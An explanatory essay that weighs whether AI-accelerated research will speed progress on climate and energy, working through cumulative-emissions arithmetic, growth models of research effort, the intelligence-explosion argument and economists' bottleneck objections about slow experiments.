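# Will AI-accelerated science speed up progress on climate and energy?

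## What the pace of research means and how research reaches the climate

AI-accelerated science is the use of artificial intelligence to help researchers make discoveries and turn them into working technology faster. The leaders of several AI companies expect it to do a great deal for the climate, though they have a commercial interest in that view. Demis Hassabis, cofounder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and its chair as of October 2026, told the journalist Billy Perrigo in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025) that he doubted countries would act together in time, and that only more technology would solve the climate problem, including new energy sources found with AI's help. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he predicted a "new golden era of discovery" in ten to fifteen years, with new materials for fusion or solar power among its results. In a 2024 essay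 quoted by the news site Capital Brief, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs that will eventually become commonplace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued more narrowly in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI-enhanced research will make it far cheaper to limit climate change, though technology is not the only thing holding progress back.

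Some critics expect slow experiments and poor incentives within science to keep the gain from AI small. Others think most of the technologies that matter already exist, so the speed of progress depends on policy and construction. People disagree partly because they use "faster science" to mean several different things.

### Why the date of a technology matters

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so the warming it causes depends on the total people have emitted since industrialisation rather than on any one year's emissions, and it rises almost linearly with that total. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimates about 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C, according to the Open Risk Manual's *Transient Climate Response to Cumulative CO2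 Emissions*.

Total CO2 emissions in 2026 will be about 43.3 billion tonnes, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), a summary of the yearly accounts by an international group of climate scientists. Fossil fuels account for 38.2 billion tonnes, and the rest comes from changes in land use, such as deforestation. Ten more years at this rate would add 433 billion tonnes and, on the IPCC's central figure, about 0.19°C of warming.

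We can use the same arithmetic to estimate the benefit of an earlier arrival. Suppose a technology, once fully in use, prevents 5 billion tonnes of CO2 emissions a year, roughly an eighth of current fossil fuel emissions. If it arrives ten years sooner, it prevents an extra 50 billion tonnes, which avoids a little over 0.02°C of warming. The result is the same if adoption is gradual, as long as the whole adoption curve moves ten years earlier. The benefit is therefore proportional to the emissions the technology eventually prevents each year, so a breakthrough that never prevents much would help little even if it came much sooner.

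Very little time remains to hold warming to 1.5°C. The Global Carbon Project estimates that people can emit another 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before warming reaches that level. The IGCC's *Summary of Key Findings* (2026), from a team that updates the IPCC's main indicators every year, gives a lower figure of 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. Either amount would last less than four years at the current rate. The IGCC team estimates that human-caused warming was 1.37°C in 2025 and expects it to reach 1.5°C around 2030 if emissions continue at current levels. A technology that goes on sale in 2035 would come too late to prevent that, but how soon it becomes available would still affect how far warming exceeds 1.5°C.

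### Four things that "faster science" can mean

Papers are the easiest research output to count. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts about 80,150 AI-related publications in the natural sciences for 2025, up 26% from 63,547 the year before. They made up 6.8% of all natural-science papers, and 8.8% in Earth science, compared with less than 1% in 2010. These figures show how widely scientists have adopted AI methods, but not whether science as a whole produced more. A chemist who adds a machine-learning model to a paper that was already planned raises the AI count without raising the total. Even a rise in the total would be weak evidence of more discoveries, because a tool that makes writing easier increases the number of papers whether or not they contain new findings. Stanford HAI also warns that the number of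 papers mentioning AI does not measure the quality of the discoveries.

Discoveries are closer to what people care about, but they have no agreed unit, so people who try to count them use patents, citations, prizes, or entries in databases of compounds or protein structures. Patents partly reflect companies' legal strategy, and citations and prizes arrive years late. Database entries are a weak measure because an AI model can produce them by the million. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, and its public database holds 200 million predicted structures. Griffin, Wallace and colleagues note in *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), a DeepMind essay, that determining one structure by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000. Multiplying the two numbers would overstate scientific progress, because nobody was about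 to study most of those proteins.

A prediction also needs validation by experiment, replication or proof. AlphaFold's predictions reached the accuracy of experiments, but not every announced result holds up so well. In *Introductory Notes* (2026), an essay introducing a journal volume on AI and science, James Manyika concedes that the advances have come with false claims, outright failures and simulated breakthroughs that did not match reality. His admission is more telling because he is a senior executive at Google.

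Technological progress is the improvement of something people can use. Engineers measure it by performance or cost, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram or the price of a solar panel per watt. These measurements often span decades, and it is easy to calculate a growth rate from them. But research is only one cause of falling prices. Larger factories, cheaper raw materials, subsidies and a glut of unsold panels also lower them. Performance records can mislead too, because they can reflect research that people can't use yet. A solar cell the size of a fingernail may hold the efficiency record for years before any factory can make a panel from it.

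Change in the world, finally, means what people build, burn and emit. This is the measure that matters for climate, but in any given year it is also the one least connected to science. The Global Carbon Project projects a 0.4% fall in fossil emissions for 2026. Part of that comes from new solar and wind power, and part from a 1.9% drop in emissions from oil, probably a short-term response to the energy shock that followed the conflict in Iran. Total CO2 emissions still rose, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, because peat fires and forest damage in Southeast Asia increased. Annual changes in these totals mostly reflect geopolitics and weather, so they are a poor guide to the effect of AI or any research programme.

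### Exponential growth and acceleration

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage each year, so the doubling time stays the same. Growth accelerates when that percentage rises, which shortens the doubling time. The table compares two imaginary technologies that both start with a performance of 100. One improves by 7% a year for three decades. The other improves by 7% a year in the first decade, 10% in the second and 14% in the third.

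| | Steady 7% a year | Doubling time | Rising growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | | 100 | |
| After 10 years | 197 | 10.2 years | 197 | 10.2 years |
| After 20 years | 387 | 10.2 years | 510 | 7.3 years |
| After 30 years | 761 | 10.2 years | 1,891 | 5.3 years |

The steady technology's growth rate never changes, but it gains 97 points in its first decade and 374 in its third, which can look like acceleration on a chart with a linear scale. If the other technology's growth rate then stayed at 14%, it would stop accelerating and return to exponential progress, with a shorter doubling time than before.

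Steady exponential growth is the historical norm. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, through electrification, the car and the computer, despite interruptions from depressions and wars. The number of transistors on a leading computer chip doubled about every two years for roughly half a century. Exponential progress in batteries or solar cells is therefore not evidence that AI has changed anything. The dispute is over whether AI will raise the growth rate, by how much and for how long. The boldest claim is that AI will fit a century of research into a decade. For that to happen, the growth rate would have to rise about tenfold, and the steady technology in the table would double every year instead of every ten years.

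### Research effort and research productivity

Whether the growth rate rises depends on research effort and research productivity. Research effort is the total research done in a year by people and AI systems. Research productivity is the progress per unit of that effort, for example the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 1,000 researchers improve a battery by 7% a year, and a generation later it takes 2,000 to keep up the same 7%, progress is still exponential but research productivity has halved. Griffin and colleagues think something similar has happened across science, with breakthroughs requiring ever more researchers.

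Economists who study growth put these quantities together in an idea production function:

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, such as the performance of a battery, and S is research effort. The constant α sets the general effectiveness of research. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra effort raises the growth rate. If λ equals 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work, as when two laboratories unknowingly test the same electrolyte. With λ at 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only about 41%. The exponent β (beta) describes how past progress affects future progress. If β is above 0, improvements get harder as they accumulate. With β at 1, each doubling of the technology's performance halves the growth rate that a given effort can achieve.

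When β is zero, a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth indefinitely. When β is above zero, the same number of researchers achieves a smaller percentage gain each year. Keeping the growth rate steady then requires effort to keep rising, so that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of the technology. A one-off increase in effort in this case raises the growth rate only temporarily, because the problem keeps getting harder.

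Dividing both sides by S gives research productivity, α · S^(λ−1) · A^(−β). It falls as effort grows if λ is below 1, and as technology advances if β is above 0. A measured decline in research productivity is therefore not enough to tell whether problems have become harder or researchers have crowded into the same ones.

AI could raise α by serving as a better instrument, or raise S by adding research labour. It might also lower λ, if thousands of copies of one model tend to work on the same ideas. The formula covers only the level of technology, and has no term for the factories, permits and power lines that come afterwards.

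### From an idea to lower emissions

A new energy technology starts as an idea, then goes through experiments, a prototype, commercialisation (the first sale of a working product) and deployment (building and installing it at a scale that changes energy use or emissions) before emissions fall. In practice the order is looser, because faults found in the field send engineers back to the laboratory. A step that is hard to speed up is a bottleneck, and it limits the pace of the whole process however fast the other steps go.

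"AI" here covers several kinds of tools. Prediction models, the oldest kind, learn from scientific data to estimate results that would otherwise need a measurement or a long calculation, such as the stability of a crystal or next week's wind. Some work in reverse, such as Microsoft's MatterGen, which generates candidate materials from a set of desired properties. Agents built on language models, the technology behind chatbots, read papers, propose hypotheses, write code and analyse results. Google's AI Co-Scientist, for instance, generates hypotheses and designs experiments. Automated laboratories add robots that carry out the physical work, with software choosing what to try next. Stanford HAI's examples include ChemAgents, a robotic chemist controlled by a language model, which makes compounds and adjusts the recipes.

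In the search for a better battery material, for example, all the software tools are useful at the idea stage. An agent can search the literature. Griffin and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which a language model extracted specific data from the relevant part of a collection of 200,000 papers within a day. A prediction model can then rank far more candidate compounds than a laboratory could make.

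Experiments are harder to speed up. Automated laboratories can run more of them and choose them better, but materials still take time to form and batteries still take time to wear out. Griffin and colleagues write that simulation will often guide physical experiments rather than replace them. Their main example is fusion, the attempt to generate power by joining light atomic nuclei. Between 2019 and 2021, DeepMind and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology Lausanne used a simulated reactor to train an AI system to control the shape of the plasma, the superheated gas in which fusion takes place. Such training can make better use of time on a real reactor, but the reactor still has to be built. ITER, the international fusion reactor whose construction they date from 2013, will begin plasma experiments in the mid-2030s at the earliest. Stanford HAI says that across the sciences, AI can propose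 more than scientists can feasibly test, and that scientists will not spend money on testing a proposal without good reason to expect a result.

At the prototype stage, AI models that imitate slow physics simulations can shorten each round of design, but people still have to build the prototype and test it until it fails. Commercialisation requires factories, safety certificates and customers willing to take a risk on an untried product. Language models can help with the design work and the paperwork, but they cannot replace the customers. In deployment, AI mostly helps people run existing equipment. For example, better weather forecasts make it easier to plan around the output of wind and solar farms.

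Emissions fall only when the new equipment replaces fossil fuel instead of adding to the total energy supply. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in world energy demand. Other sources, including fossil fuels, meet the rest, and the project concludes that clean energy is not yet growing fast enough for a lasting decline in fossil emissions.

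## The case that AI will fit a century of research into a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed argument for a tenfold rise in the growth rate of technology. Will MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse work at Forethought, a group that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI. They compare the growth of human research effort, about 4% a year, with the growth of AI research effort, about 25-fold a year. Slowing population growth will eventually hold the human rate below 4%. While AI does only a small part of the world's research, its growth barely affects the total. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers together, which they call parity, total research effort grows almost as fast as AI's contribution.

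AI could quickly overtake people as the main source of research effort. Suppose people supply 100 units this year and AI supplies 1. A year later people supply 104 and AI 25, so the total has risen by 28%. In the following year people supply 108 and AI 625, and the total has grown almost sixfold since the year before.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a century of progress in a decade by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In this timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. They think AI is more likely than not to bring change at this pace, even allowing for slow experiments.

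Amodei had made a similar prediction in his 2024 essay, describing a "compressed 21st century" in which AI would let biologists and doctors achieve in five to ten years what would otherwise take fifty to a hundred. He didn't use a growth model, but relied on his judgement of which obstacles extra intelligence could remove. He expected a tenfold speed-up instead of a hundredfold one partly because experiments are slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse extended the claim to technology as a whole and quantified it.

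### Where the 25-fold figure comes from

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could make the same contribution. They estimate its growth by multiplying two trends. Each year, running a model of a given ability takes about a tenth as much computation as the year before, and the computing capacity available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let companies run about 25 times as many copies of an equally capable model as the year before.

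The tenfold figure comes mainly from prices. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-3.5 to process a million tokens, the word fragments that language models take in and produce. Less than three years later, a model that scored better on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04 for the same amount, a 500-fold drop. The estimate for computing capacity is based on the total processing power of Nvidia's AI chips, which has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Growth in AI companies' revenue suggests a similar number.

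*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also gives a theoretical reason to expect running costs to keep falling. Developers increase the computation in their largest training runs about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of computation about three times as effective each year, so effective training computation grows more than tenfold a year. The main text assumes that each doubling of effective training computation roughly halves the cost of running a model. A footnote cites a board-game experiment that supports this assumption, but also research on language models which implies that halving the running cost takes four times as much effective training computation. Running costs would then fall only about threefold a year, and the figure of 25 would shrink to about 8. The fall in actual prices is therefore better evidence than this theoretical argument.

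Newer data have raised both inputs. Roodman and Bye (2026) wrote *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* for Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. They found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill falls 13-fold a year. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the fall at about 47% per quarter since 2023. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

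Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, on an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Multiplying the 13 from the price trend by 2.6 gives about 34, and multiplying it by 4.6 gives about 60. But both results count some progress twice, because part of the fall in prices comes from cheaper chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computation each year. Removing that gain from the price trend lowers the 34 to 25, and would have lowered their own original figure of 25 to about 19.

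The price trend is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates of the yearly fall in price, which range from about threefold on one mathematics competition to a thousandfold at some levels of performance. Even at the lowest rate, AI effort would grow about eightfold a year. More importantly, all these estimates track the price of passing tests, and the cost of useful research may not fall at the same rate.

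### How much effort a century of progress takes

The idea production function converts research effort into progress. Let g0 be the old growth rate of effort and g the new one. If effort grows at rate g for ten years, and technology ends up where it would have been after a century at the old rate, then

1 + (g0/g)(e^(10λg) − 1) = e^(100λg0)

The left side describes the fast decade and the right side the slow century. The exponent β cancels out because both paths end at the same level of technology and require researchers to solve the same increasingly hard problems.

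If λ is 1 and g0 is 4%, the right side is e^4, or about 54.6. The two sides are equal when g is about 0.68, so research effort has to nearly double every year and rise about 900-fold over the decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give two figures for the total increase in research effort, "600 or more" and, later, roughly 1,000. In their footnotes, they set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, following estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for 1930 to 2015. With a β of 2.4, each doubling of the technology level cuts the growth from a given effort by a factor of about five. In the 600-fold case, effort jumps about 21-fold at the start and then grows by 40% a year. Effort that arrives early has longer to produce results, so the final total can be smaller. The 1,000-fold increase corresponds to effort doubling every year for ten years.

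With λ at 0.75 and smooth growth, however, the formula requires research effort to grow about 2,700-fold to fit a century of progress into a decade. Doubling every year would deliver only about 80 years of progress. The published figures are therefore somewhat low for the paper's own parameters, but the paper projects far more growth than the formula requires. In its conservative case, power shortages stop training runs from getting larger, and AI does not speed up its own development. Computing capacity for running models still doubles every year and efficiency improves 2.5-fold, so AI effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this would bring more than 300 years of progress.

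The table applies the formula to different values of λ, with human effort growing at 4% a year on the old path.

| λ | Rise in effort needed for a century in a decade | Progress in a decade if effort rises ten-million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 900-fold | 310 years |
| 0.75 | about 2,700-fold | 280 years |
| 0.5 | about 27,000-fold | 220 years |
| 0.25 | about 32-million-fold | 86 years |

The conservative case would therefore fall short of a century of research only if duplication of work were very severe. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that λ is above 0.5 for human researchers, and they suspect it is higher for AI. Some of what looks like duplication among human researchers may be a fall in average ability as the profession grows, because the ablest people join first. Copies of an AI model would be equally able, but they might all pursue the same ideas.

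The calculation's weakness is that it extrapolates far beyond the data. The effective number of researchers rose roughly 20-fold between 1930 and 2020. Nobody has observed a thousandfold rise in ten years, let alone a ten-million-fold one, and the exponents may not hold at that scale.

### Whether AI will match human researchers

The argument depends on AI matching human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think will probably happen within two decades and perhaps well within one. When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, it did little better than guessing on a test of PhD-level science, and 18 months later the best models outscored experts. The length of machine-learning tasks that leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months. If that continued, AI would be able to do many month-long tasks within three to six years. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that these tasks are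 tidier than real research, where people have to choose a direction, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for a result.

Epoch AI tried six of the best models of late 2026, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Running many cheap copies of a model does not by itself close this gap, and may not help if the model cannot tell which experiment is worth doing. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, but that is an upper bound which assumes they run on cheap models.

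The 25-fold growth rate describes how fast the number of copies could grow once a model is good enough to replace a researcher, so it too is little help in predicting when that will happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research effort then rises in line with the number of copies, a constant share of them does research, and the extra copies are no less useful than the first. They call the link between copies and effort reasonable but open to disagreement. They also leave out gains from smarter models, which could make growth faster than 25-fold.

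AI researchers have long been divided over the argument. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, asked about the argument for a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent put the chance that this argument is broadly correct at 41–60%. The median estimate of the chance of explosive progress was 20% within two years of AI outperforming people at every task, and 80% within thirty years. Answers had changed little since 2016.

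### Whether growth would continue after parity

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training runs to grow by another factor of about 10,000 before they reach limits on power and other inputs, probably by 2035. They also note signs that the largest part of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, is yielding smaller gains than before. AI could offset these limits by improving its own algorithms, with each improvement helping to produce the next, but this feedback loop might slow to a stop. They compare it with the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959, which must have helped Xerox's engineers design later photocopiers but didn't lead to runaway progress in photocopier technology. The loop can sustain itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. They put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

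The century claim could hold even if growth ended early, because progress depends on all the effort supplied during the decade. With λ at 1, a single jump to 134 times the original effort, held constant for ten years, would produce a century of progress. With λ at 0.75, the jump would need to be about 250-fold. At 25-fold growth a year, AI would supply either amount within two years of parity. Sceptics would therefore do better to dispute parity, or to show that something other than thinking limits research, than to predict that growth in AI will eventually slow.

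### Physical experiments

The calculation so far assumes that research consists only of thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that more thinking becomes less useful if laboratories, equipment and technicians do not grow with it, and that some experiments must run one after another. To allow for this, they raise the increase in effort they require from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, still far below ten-million-fold. In another footnote, they concede that the case becomes unclear if researchers increasingly run out of work they can do in parallel.

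Their main reply is that the claim concerns the average pace of technology. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, the world could still get a century of progress from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation. This defends the claim about the average, but it weakens the argument for any particular field. If most of the progress were in software and mathematics, batteries might not improve at all.

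The other replies matter more for energy. If experiments are the bottleneck, people could devote the equivalent of millions of years of AI research to choosing the most informative ones and analysing the results. They would also have a strong incentive to build more laboratories and automate them. In some fields, good simulations could replace experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse include materials science among these fields, and it supplies many of the improvements in batteries and solar cells. These are reasons to expect some acceleration in energy research, but none shows that it would be tenfold.

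Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also predicts that the physical parts of scientific research will probably have advanced proportionally less by 2030 than the digital parts. This would create strong incentives to remove the physical bottlenecks, according to the report.

### How soon it could happen

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In early 2026 he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he had changed his mind by November.

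His main reason is the speed of AI's recent advances in mathematics, where it has solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. He accepts that AI has been better at answering well-defined questions than at inventing new theories, but argues that AI research mostly involves well-defined questions. Developers care whether a new training method produces a better model, and they can find out by running it. Many advances also come from combining known ideas. He cites an AI researcher's view that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did.

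If Patel is right, parity in AI research is close. His argument applies less easily to energy. A computer can check a proof, and a training run can test an algorithm, but nobody can test a battery's lifetime that quickly. Patel relies on AI researchers to close that gap by producing systems that are better at everything.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that software progress can go so far by itself. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), he gave a 10–20% chance that within three years AI would improve itself through many rounds using a roughly fixed stock of chips and data. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

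AI could still fit a century of research into a decade if his forecast is right, but it would happen later. If parity came in 2040 instead of 2030, ten more years of emissions at today's rate would add about 0.19°C of warming before that decade began.

### The climate version

MacAskill and Moorhouse extend their argument from ideas to construction, though they do not make a case about the climate. If AI can control skilled robots, they argue, robots could build factories, power plants and more robots, and the supply of human labour would no longer limit industry. Output might then double every few years or even months. People would have to build the first robots, so growth would start gradually. This would speed up deployment as well as discovery. It is more speculative than the research claim, however, because it needs capable and cheap robots as well as capable AI.

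Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the climate argument directly in a September 2026 interview with the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein. According to the quotations in Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026), Huang said there was no question that the world would use "a lot more fossil fuel" in four or five years. But he thought the world had never been better prepared to move to sustainable energy over the next decade, and he advised anyone who wants to turn a corner on climate change to "lean into AI". He did not say which technology would drive the shift, but mentioned solar, fission, fusion and hydropower as possibilities.

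*黄仁勋最新访谈* ("Jensen Huang's latest interview"), a Chinese summary of the interview by 冷眸 (2026), reports Huang's argument that AI will increase fossil fuel use in the short term but bring more investment into sustainable energy in the long term. That could happen without any acceleration in science. The extra emissions would also come before the savings, and because carbon dioxide accumulates, the savings would have to cancel those emissions before the climate benefited. Huang, whose company sells AI chips, gave no figures for either the emissions or the savings.

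Other technology leaders have named research goals that the century argument could apply to. Jacobin reports that Hassabis hopes for a "perfect battery", Amodei for carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat, and the investor Reid Hoffman for help with fusion. Andrew Ng, who cofounded the Google Brain research team, thinks AI could improve the science of cooling the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. None of these hopes comes with an estimate of when it would reduce emissions or by how much.

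Andrew Beebe, who invests in climate technology, argues in Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026) that his field has spent three years looking only at AI's demand for electricity. He acknowledges that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $745 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres, and that data centres will use 3–5% of the world's electricity by 2030. Google's emissions in 2024 were more than 50% higher than five years earlier, although Beebe thinks it worked harder than its peers to find clean power. His examples of AI's benefits include a 17-week trial in 2024 on 2,400 transatlantic flights, in which Google tested a system for avoiding contrails, the ice clouds behind aircraft that trap heat. Avoiding contrails could help the climate soon because it works with existing aircraft, but it is not evidence that AI will make discoveries arrive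 ten times faster.

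## The case that slow experiments and poor incentives will limit the gain

MacAskill and Moorhouse think enough extra thinking can overcome the delays from slow experiments. Several growth economists think experiments set a limit that no amount of thinking can raise. Other critics worry more about what scientists will do with AI, because universities and funders reward papers more reliably than they reward knowledge.

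### The steps AI cannot speed up

Suppose a battery project takes ten months. Researchers spend seven of them reading, planning, writing code and analysing data, and three charging and discharging test cells. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the seven months shrink to about two days, but the cells still need three months. In general, if a share p of a project's time becomes s times faster, the whole project runs faster by a factor of

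1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If thinking takes 70% of a project's time (p) and becomes 100 times faster (s), the whole project becomes about 3.3 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would add almost nothing, because the factor cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), which is also about 3.3. To make the project ten times faster, thinking would have to take more than 90% of the original time. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much one faster component speeds up a whole computer.

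The 70% figure is a rough guess. In a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use it as the weight given to thinking in research, because wages make up about 70% of US research spending. But that is a share of spending rather than time, and it includes the wages of people who run experiments by hand.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs the same experiments however well people plan them. Economists use a more flexible formula, called a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

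effort = [θC^ρ + (1 − θ)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C is the amount of thinking and K is the amount of experimental work, and both start at 1. The weight θ (theta) sets how much thinking matters at the start. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is 1, the two are interchangeable, and the lower ρ is, the more each depends on the other.

With ρ at −1, θ at 0.5 and K fixed at 1, ten times as much thinking raises effort 1.8-fold, and unlimited thinking only doubles it. If θ is 0.7 instead, the limit is a 3.3-fold increase, as in the battery project. The table shows how much effort rises for other values of ρ, with θ at 0.5 and no extra experiments.

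| ρ | 10 times as much thinking | 100 times as much | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| −1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 0.6 | 4.6 | 35 | no ceiling |

MacAskill and Moorhouse set ρ to 0 in their formula. With their weight of 0.7 on thinking, a 10,000-fold increase in thinking raises research effort about 630-fold, even if nobody builds another laboratory. With ρ at −1, the same increase raises effort 3.3-fold. If effort stayed at 3.3 times its old path for a decade, the idea production function (with λ at 1) would give about 24 years of progress in that time, which is a large gain but far short of a century's worth.

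The ceiling exists only while K is fixed. If laboratories could run ten times as many useful experiments, the ceiling would be ten times higher. So the disagreement is about the value of ρ and how fast experimental work can grow.

### Weak links in the economy

In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. He notes that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones calls such steps weak links, and thinks growth will accelerate sharply only once machines can do the vast majority of them.

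Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the idea. They treat the economy as a set of tasks that all have to be done, and ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of them. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). They set it at 0.3, so ρ is about −2.3. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, and infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. They roughly estimate that work a person could do remotely at a computer makes up a third of the economy. Infinite productivity in all of that work would raise output by about 18%.

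They also simulate a future in which AI automates research as well as production. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Jones and Tonetti's evidence for a low σ comes partly from the market for computers. Computing power has become much cheaper and more abundant, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. If computers could easily replace other inputs, companies would have spent a growing share of their money on them. They also cite a review that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.3, though two recent estimates are between 0.4 and 0.7.

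These figures describe the whole economy, and the trade-off between thinking and experiments may be different. The simulations also depend on the past rate of automation, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT to list an industry's tasks and judge when machines took over each one. They call this a "heroic measurement". They calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across US business, but that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points if ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true one.

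The main objection is about timing. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to Jones, Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. Both sides could accept the same formula and still disagree about when machines will be able to do the last few tasks.

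### Weak links in research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones applies the same reasoning to laboratories. He cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found that ρ was below 0 in all of them and about −1 in the median field. This evidence is more directly relevant than economy-wide data, but Jones and Ahmadpoor estimated ρ from differences in the people who worked on each project, not in how much thinking and experimental work it involved.

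Jones assumes that a laboratory has a fixed budget and can move money from steps that become cheap to steps that remain expensive. He also assumes that machines and other non-labour inputs make up a third of research spending. With ρ at −1, infinitely productive machines would make progress 2.25 times faster if people kept doing all their current tasks. If AI could improve only half of the machine tasks, because the rest involve equipment such as telescopes and particle accelerators, progress would be 1.44 times faster.

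Replacing people makes a much bigger difference. If machines were infinitely productive and also took over a quarter of researchers' tasks, progress could be four times faster. If they took over 90%, it could be 225 times faster. For a tenfold gain, machines need to take over about half of those tasks, however good they are at the rest. AlphaFold shows why a narrow advance is not enough. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* reports that Hassabis described it as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". Jones replies, in effect, that predicting protein structures is one step in designing a drug, and that a huge improvement in that step has not sped up the others much.

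The only direct estimates of how well thinking can replace experiments come from AI research itself, where experiments run on computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power as the prices of the two changed. When they measured experiments by total computing power, σ was 2.58 (ρ of about 0.6), which means that thinking can replace experiments fairly easily. When they counted how many experiments the companies could run on models nearly as large as their largest, σ was close to zero, which means that thinking can hardly replace experiments.

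Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations. They also had to assume, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that each company's research used a third as much computing power as its training runs in every year. They could not say which result was right, so the exponent that determines whether AI can greatly accelerate research is unknown even in the field where companies have the most reason to measure it.

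### Getting more out of experiments

If thinking became cheaper, a laboratory could spend the savings on more experiments. If thinking takes 70% of its budget and then becomes free, the same budget can buy 3.3 times as many experiments. With ρ at −1, the total gain rises from 3.3-fold to about 11-fold. This works only if the laboratory can buy more equipment and hire more technicians at today's prices, and can run the experiments at the same time. A company can learn more about its batteries by testing ten times as many cells, but it still has to wait a year for the results of a year-long test.

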